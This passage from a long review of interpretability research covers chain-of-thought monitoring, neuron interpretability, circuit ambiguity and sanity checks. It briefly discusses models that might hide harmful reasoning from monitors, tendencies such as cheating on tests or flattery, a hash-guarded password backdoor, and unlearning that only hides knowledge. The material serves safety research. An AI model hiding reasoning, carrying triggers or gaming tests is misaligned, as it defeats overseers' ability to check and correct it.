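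The paper qualifies this claim. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but it might be only the harmless part. A model might also start using words in ways people cannot decode, though habits learned from human text make this less likely. Some harmful actions may also require little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important tasks.

AISI's measurement gives a rough idea of the limit. In competition maths, Sol had to write out its reasoning once problems reached about four minutes, and Astra once they reached about half an hour. Tasks that need far more reasoning than this still have to leave a trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still concludes that it needs ways to audit models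 beyond reading what they write.

The point about memory has held up better than the three assumptions. On a task too long for the context window, a plan can survive only in the agent's notes or the files it edits, and developers can read all of these, as they could read Claude's notes on its Pokémon game. But a tendency, such as flattering people or cheating on tests, can persist without being written down, because the same weights produce it at every call.

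Reading the reasoning is also very useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. This was still true of Astra, despite its shorter reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed having a model such as GPT-4 check an agent's plans for danger and stop the agent if a plan failed the check. OpenAI now runs automated monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions in all of Astra's work with tools.

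Whether agents' reasoning stays readable depends partly on what developers measure and reward. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to grade reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer. This grading takes little enough compute to repeat throughout development.

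*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and trains models to write reasoning from which a monitor can predict their behaviour. This worked whether or not the models' reasoning had become uninformative, and it also made the reasoning more faithful. The paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may omit the relevant information, the reasoning may include it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The first is the most serious because even a better monitor cannot recover information the model never wrote. The researchers do not yet know how well these gains would survive further training, particularly as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

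## How much of a model has been read: the dispute over neurons and features

As models do more without writing out their reasoning, it matters more how much of the network itself people can read. Most researchers had long considered single neurons a poor place to start because of superposition, and had turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons, and that most neurons have one recognisable job, even in models with trillions of weights.

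Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup, and previously studied neurons at OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a lot to gain if the essay's claim is right, which makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

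### The neuron for cars and cats

The most famous example of a tangled neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network had run out of neurons and stored two unrelated concepts in one. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review.

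Cammarata also takes back a 2019 discovery. Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the feature there. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

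The last layer of InceptionV1 is a harder case, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements developed since its release, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

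This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent than a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories.

### What counts as one job

In language models, Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to mix unrelated uses to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from earlier ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find these uses unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated uses, because it was often active when the next word was "boat" and the analysis tool covered only the preceding text.

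Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

SiLU turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so the first sum works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second sum determines the sign of the activation $a$. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's fixed vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and each can have a different role.

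In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Results from 2023 were far worse. By the most generous measure of a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron in the small model studied scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

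Part of this increase may come from the counting method. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each pole, counts as two poles with one job each. If the poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). The 2023 projects also used different models and tests. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

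Deciding after the fact which of a neuron's uses are related is also risky, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two. Watching the neuron during training helps, because it shows whether the intermediate step from "iy" to "diy" occurred.

### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each feed-forward layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

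They first tested how many neurons matter at once. At each layer and token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron therefore has most of its effect on the rest of the network when it is strongly active, roughly in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range of activations.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

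Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested what another model could do with it:

- Given a passage, the model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active, when the alternatives were random texts.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations that the model had predicted from the description, this undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage. The test covered text where the neuron was strongly active.
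- The model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, since a vague description would be unlikely to lead to such text. The first is easier to achieve, because "American states" might work nearly as well as "Colorado" against random text. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000 and the description wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it would give about 50 false alarms for every correct flag.

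### What a neuron adds

A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because researchers describe only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". An earlier automated description of the neuron did not mention John because it was based only on the text that activates the neuron.

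In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

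Shone and Dunlap did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it supports Goodfire's claim from outside Goodfire. In the second part of the study, they tested whether neurons are useful for safety work without any further training. An AI agent or a simple search picked suitable neurons from their descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing a retrained model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. In models that were supposed to have unlearned dangerous facts about cybersecurity, most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

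Others had made a case for neurons before Cammarata. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of neurons that represent a single concept, as well as of superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons divide up a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to handle a test of grammar.

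### More neurons for each token

The figure of 2.9 per cent comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, each time keeping as many neurons as necessary to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

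| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days for a single token, even if every label were perfect. Arora and colleagues' circuit is much smaller because it accounts for one skill, whereas these neurons are needed to preserve everything the model does with the text.

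The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the analysis includes an expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. By their rule, the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai suggests another reason for caution, which is that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look selective because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens by an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

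### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be sincere

Critics responded to the essay before Goodfire published its measurements, and *Media Monitor* summarised their comments. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons remains an open question.

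Potts's remark about a hunch has lost some force since November, but the other objections are as strong as before because Cammarata and Hilton are describing different things. Cammarata counts a neuron if someone can say when it is active or what it adds. Hilton's figure is for the inner workings as a whole, and explaining those also requires knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

In the small network that learned to add modulo 113, for example, someone could have labelled 85 per cent of the neurons with the right frequency without realising that the network adds by rotation.

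Researchers could name most of a model's neurons and still explain only a tiny share of the connections between them, as a rough calculation for GPT-3 shows. The model has 96 layers of about 49,000 neurons, or 4.7 million in total. Each neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which makes about 11 trillion pairs. If researchers had named 90 per cent of the neurons and explained 100 connections for each of those, they would have explained about 0.004 per cent of the pairs. Hilton may have had a different calculation in mind, and most of these pairs probably hardly matter. The neuron count also leaves out attention heads.

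Researchers also cannot assume that known parts combine in a simple way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors that each made a model do a certain task, but adding them together made it do an unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths, so the right label for a direction can depend on its strength. Because Hewitt deliberately looked for these vectors, the results show that such cases exist but not that they are common among a model's own neurons.

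### The cost of replacing activations

Besides counting labels, researchers can measure coverage by replacing a model's activations with values derived from their explanation and checking how much worse the model performs. Sparse autoencoders do badly on this test. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders usually made a model perform about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To study circuits, researchers would have to do this at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

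Many papers had made the damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 8.0 when someone sets a layer's activations to zero and to 2.3 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces them. The reconstruction has then recovered

$$\frac{8.0-2.3}{8.0-2.0}=95\%$$

of the loss. But a large part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If that part is 1.7, the reconstruction has doubled the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.6. In studies of how models improve with scale, the avoidable part shrinks slowly, roughly as

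$$L-1.7\;\propto\;C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is the training compute. To halve it, developers need about 100 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.15}\approx 102$). A recovery of 95 per cent can therefore mean losing the benefit of 99 per cent of the training.

Gao agreed that the usual percentages are misleadingly high and suggested also measuring whether people can explain when each feature is active. Nanda thought the estimate seemed true but noted that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, so any conversion into compute is uncertain.

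By the same reasoning, Goodfire's 2.9 per cent increase in loss looks more serious. With the invented numbers above, the loss would rise from 2.0 to 2.058, equivalent to training the model with about 30 per cent of its compute. That is still much better than Bushnaq's figures for sparse autoencoders, even though Goodfire removed neurons in every layer at once. However, Goodfire kept the real activations of the strongest neurons, so the experiment measures how many neurons the model needs, not how well anyone understands them.

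### Decomposing weights and training sparse networks

Some researchers take apart the weights instead of the activations. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where each piece reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. They look for pieces such that only a few matter on any given input. The pieces have to add up to the original matrix, so the method is meant to account for the whole of it, although someone still has to find out what each piece does.

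Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, uses a result from Goodfire's version of this method. If a feed-forward layer stored many more features than it has neurons, the method should find more active pieces than neurons, but it found fewer. Linsefors also gives theoretical reasons, including that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, features do overlap in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer. GPT-3 has 384 neurons for every dimension of its stream (96 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions). This would explain why researchers still need other tools to read the stream even though neurons can be fairly clean. The count of pieces is only moderately strong evidence, because a decomposition could also miss or merge some pieces.

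Researchers can also train networks that are easier to read from the start. In 2023, Anthropic listed this as an alternative to sparse autoencoders and suggested encouraging networks to have few active neurons. Gao's team goes further by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few enough connections for a person to follow. This addresses Hilton's complaint more directly than labels do, because the connections are part of the explanation. But so far the method has explained only small networks built for the purpose. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that some of the benefit might come from ordinary improvements to architecture, without a special restriction on the weights.

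### Labels written by AI agents

Early automated labelling used a language model to write one description of each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises this because a single description of a neuron with several functions tends to be vague, and because the method never uses the neuron's activity to check and revise the description.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent run experiments instead. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the hypothesis where it failed. One feature had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent found that it responded mainly to informal French. Another feature responded to both code with equations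 and technical scientific writing, so the agent reported that it had several meanings.

Under the researchers' scoring system, a revised label came first for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the model used. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the original label competed with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time. The French example is more convincing, because the agent found a specific error and corrected it.

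Labels can also fit well without explaining anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this with a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They note that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A count of good labels therefore needs to be compared with the count the same procedure produces on a network with random weights.

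### A measurement that could settle the dispute

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly. That could settle whether most neurons have one main job, but Hilton could accept the result and still say that researchers understand almost nothing. A test that both sides should care about would have to use the labels to run the model:

1. Agents describe each neuron from one set of texts, including what drives it and what it adds.
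2. On new texts, a simulator predicts each neuron's activation from its description and from the activations of earlier neurons. It must not see the text itself, because a capable language model could work out much of the answer from the text without help from the description.
3. The researchers replace the real activations with these predictions, in more and more neurons and in all layers at once. They express the lost performance as lost training compute.
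4. They repeat the test after shuffling the descriptions among the neurons, to find out how much the descriptions contribute.

If the model worked nearly as well with most of its neurons replaced by simulations based on their descriptions, the 90 per cent figure would reflect real understanding of the feed-forward layers, and 0.01 per cent would be far too low. If it became useless even though each description worked well alone, the critics would be right that the main difficulty is how neurons combine. Tigges and colleagues' result of 73 per cent is a start, but they simulated neurons in the range where descriptions work best, and small errors in many neurons could add up.

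Neurons may also be easy to describe on encyclopaedia articles but much harder on the inputs that worry safety researchers. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The full test would take too much computation to run soon, because the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and the simulator would have to make a prediction for each one at every token. Researchers could start with a circuit of about 100 neurons, such as Arora and colleagues' circuit for grammar, and measure how quickly the errors grow as they add more.

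## Whether an explanation can be proved right, and whether some opacity is permanent

If a simulator used neuron labels to reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly, the labels would be useful, but the test would cover only the texts tried, and a very different set of labels might have done equally well. Some researchers think nobody can fully remove these doubts. They argue that finding the right explanation may be too hard for any computer, that incompatible explanations may fit the same network, and that a method may return a convincing explanation where there is nothing to find.

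Some networks would be opaque in principle. Suppose a programmer builds one that behaves well unless the prompt contains a secret password. Websites typically store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, because a hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the network also stores only a hash, an engineer could understand every neuron in it and still not know which prompt makes it misbehave.

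So as long as hashes are secure, no practical method can find every hidden trigger in every possible network. But the engineer would notice that the network compares its input with a stored hash, and that is suspicious enough to reject the network. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a mechanism. The dispute is therefore mainly about how closely trained language models resemble the hard cases.

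### Two explanations of one small network

The problem of competing explanations already arises with four neurons. The function XOR takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of them is 1. The following network computes it:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

$$\text{output}=\tfrac12 h_1+\tfrac12 h_2+\tfrac12 h_3-h_4$$

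An output above ¼ counts as yes.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If someone switches off $h_3$ and $h_4$, the other two neurons still get every answer right, with an output of ½ for yes, by detecting a 1 in one place and a 0 in the other. If someone switches off $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, $h_3$ and $h_4$ also get every answer right, by counting the ones and cancelling the result if there are two. Neither pair works if it loses a neuron, so a researcher who found only one pair could present it as a complete and minimal explanation.

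Switching off one neuron at a time would be misleading here. Only the loss of $h_4$ changes an answer, and the network then outputs yes for two ones. The researcher might conclude that $h_4$ is the essential part, although $h_1$ and $h_2$ can do the task without it.

Even a single pair of neurons can be interpreted in more than one way. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ could be two detectors, or they could together measure the distance between $a$ and $b$. The two interpretations agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

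I designed this network to be ambiguous, but training produces ambiguous ones too. In an earlier paper (2025), Méloux and colleagues went through all the possible explanations of small networks trained on functions of this kind. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

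Better experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. In the XOR network, the output for yes falls from 1 to ½ when either pair is off. Measuring the size of the output, instead of just recording yes or no, shows that both pairs contribute equally. The right explanation is that the network uses both methods at once. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, and recommend more targeted interventions as the main remedy.

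Scientists also commonly prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops such criteria for interpretability. But simplicity gives no reason to prefer one pair of neurons over another of the same size. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that many incompatible circuits remained after they kept only the faithful and minimal ones.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

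Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six give the correct output for all four inputs. For GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons, the number of subsets has about 1.4 million digits. A clever method might not need to try them all, just as a computer can sort a list without trying every order. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such methods exist.

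Their results use the idea of an NP-hard problem. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A method whose steps double with every additional neuron soon becomes too slow to use. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide fast methods for everything in NP, including many problems for which decades of research have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

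Adolfi and colleagues studied ordinary feed-forward networks, which are components of transformers. One of their problems is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same answer as the whole network on one input. They proved that this is NP-hard and that it stays hard for shallow networks. Even finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest size is intractable. They proved similar results for finding a small set of neurons to switch off or patch to change an answer.

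The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. In the XOR network, $h_3$ alone gives the right answer on the input 1, 0 but the wrong one on 1, 1. That network has only four inputs, so anyone can check them all, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. Even someone who has guessed the right circuit may therefore be unable to confirm it. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful in tests and then fail on other inputs.

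These results concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, every fast method fails on some networks, but the results don't show that trained language models are among them. Finding the weights that best fit a network's training data is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet companies train networks all the time because they only need good weights, not the best ones. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the problem for a single input can be turned into a well-studied type of logic puzzle that programs often solve quickly in practice. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

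They also found an easier problem whose solution is still useful. A researcher can switch off neurons one after another until the answer changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron switched off is essential to it. On the input 1, 0, the XOR network's answer stays the same when $h_1$ and then $h_2$ are switched off, but changes when $h_3$ is switched off too. The procedure therefore returns $h_3$ and $h_4$, with $h_3$ as the critical neuron, although this input doesn't need $h_4$. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method for finding circuits works much like this, which would explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts.

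The hardness results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. This limit is probably permanent, but a circuit can be a useful explanation without being the smallest.

### Several circuits in real language models

Larger networks allow more competing explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that share few connections and all reproduce the model's behaviour. This is partly because a model's score for a token is a sum of contributions, and 30 contributions have more than a billion subsets. If each contribution lies between 0 and 1, the totals lie between 0 and 30, so tens of thousands of subsets must have totals within a thousandth of each other. A difference that small changes the model's choice only if two tokens are almost tied. However, some of these subsets may agree only by coincidence,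 and those would explain little about how the model works.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured how often alternatives occur in practice. Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons must be removed to produce such a result.

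The experiment used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered the first step, whose correct answer here is "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer. Twelve random neurons never had this effect.

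Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data.

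This is a small study of models with at most 1.7 billion weights. It shows only that different neurons can push a model towards the same answer, not that they compute it by different methods, which would be more surprising. But it means that a statement like "these 18 neurons produce the answer" can be misleading even when the experiment behind it is sound.

The circuits found also depend on the units used to build them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

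Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. Two explanations may differ only in their level of detail, as some accounts of modular addition do, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several such interpretations of one circuit can all be faithful. Differences matter more when the explanations make different predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers must make in a circuit analysis, all within reasonable limits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Anyone who relies on one of these circuits for a safety decision should therefore know what the others predict.

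### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often state an explanation as an algorithm with intermediate values. To test it, they apply activation patching to the part of the activations that supposedly holds one of these values, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

An intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers convert the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert them back. They usually allow only linear conversions, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the conversion can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different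 activations, so no information about the input is lost.

The XOR network shows how this can happen. Its four inputs produce four different lists of activations, and a flexible conversion can name these four states in any way:

- It can name each state by the values of $a$ and $b$. If a researcher swaps in $a$ from another run, the network moves to the state for the new pair and gives the right answer for it. It seems to store the inputs separately and combine them later.
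- It can name each state by the value of $a$ and the answer to XOR. If the researcher swaps in the answer from another run, the network gives that answer. It seems to have finished the computation already.

The two algorithms disagree about where the computation happens, and both have an accuracy of 100 per cent.

Sutter and colleagues then tried flexible conversions on the Pythia language models, which have public weights. The task was to complete sentences about two people. For example, if a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. But with a flexible enough conversion, the proposed algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. Linear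 conversions came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

The flexible conversion had apparently done much of the computation itself. Allowing only linear conversions makes the test informative again, but its result then depends on the assumption that models store values linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this assumption, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a value with a causal role non-linearly. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, and small recurrent networks do store some sequences non-linearly.

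### Plausible results from random weights

Méloux and colleagues based their warning about networks with random weights partly on a test of sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. An AI system labelled the autoencoders' features, and the researchers tested how well the labels identified the tokens on which a feature was active. The trained and random versions of the largest model scored very similarly.

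Features in a network with random weights can have accurate labels because the text itself has structure. The network still responds in the same way each time it receives the token "Paris", so a feature can be active on that token, and a label that names the token can be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

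In the random networks, however, most features responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, which suggests that they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score for the labels is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found what a model has learned, though they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail to find it.

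In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. For example, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

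The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic setting, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. All four types mainly found the most frequent features, which is worrying for safety because a dangerous feature might rarely be active.

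A real result may also fail to support the explanation attached to it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had received further training on example answers. The detection still worked when random directions replaced the autoencoder's features. The further training had changed the activations, but successful detection was not evidence that the features were meaningful. This check used only one set of random directions.

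Some methods are less prone to finding features in untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in untrained versions of three models. It found none in two of them and 11 in the third, so its results on trained models are harder to dismiss as artefacts.

Comparisons with random neurons can miss problems too. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

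Controls like these often need little computation. Méloux and colleagues calculate that 20 randomised versions are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, because the real result would beat all 20 by chance only once in 21 times. Many need no retraining, so researchers have little excuse for leaving them out. But beating a random network shows only that a method has picked up something from training, and several explanations may still pass the same test.

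### The conjecture of explanatory optimism

People who hope to explain trained networks need some reason to think an understandable explanation exists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that the field aim for explanatory faithfulness. Roughly, an explanation is faithful if it matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Claude's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1 would fail this test if it actually uses the parallel paths shown in its attribution graph.

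The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise. Its proponents argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless the conjecture is true.

The restriction to networks that generalise matters because a network that has memorised a random table has no explanation much shorter than the table. To get unseen cases right, a network must use some regularity, which an explanation can describe. The network that learned to add by rotation is the best example.

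However, a regularity that helps a network may not be easy for people to grasp. Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic suggests an intermediate possibility, in which each rule is simple but the answer depends on hundreds of them. People could then understand each rule even if nobody could keep them all in mind. The conjecture is a reasonable working assumption, but success on small networks is weak evidence that it holds for everything a language model does.

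### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) offers a way to measure understanding without first deciding which explanation is true. It uses explanations of small transformers to prove that they reach at least a certain accuracy. The transformers are trained to find the largest number in a list.

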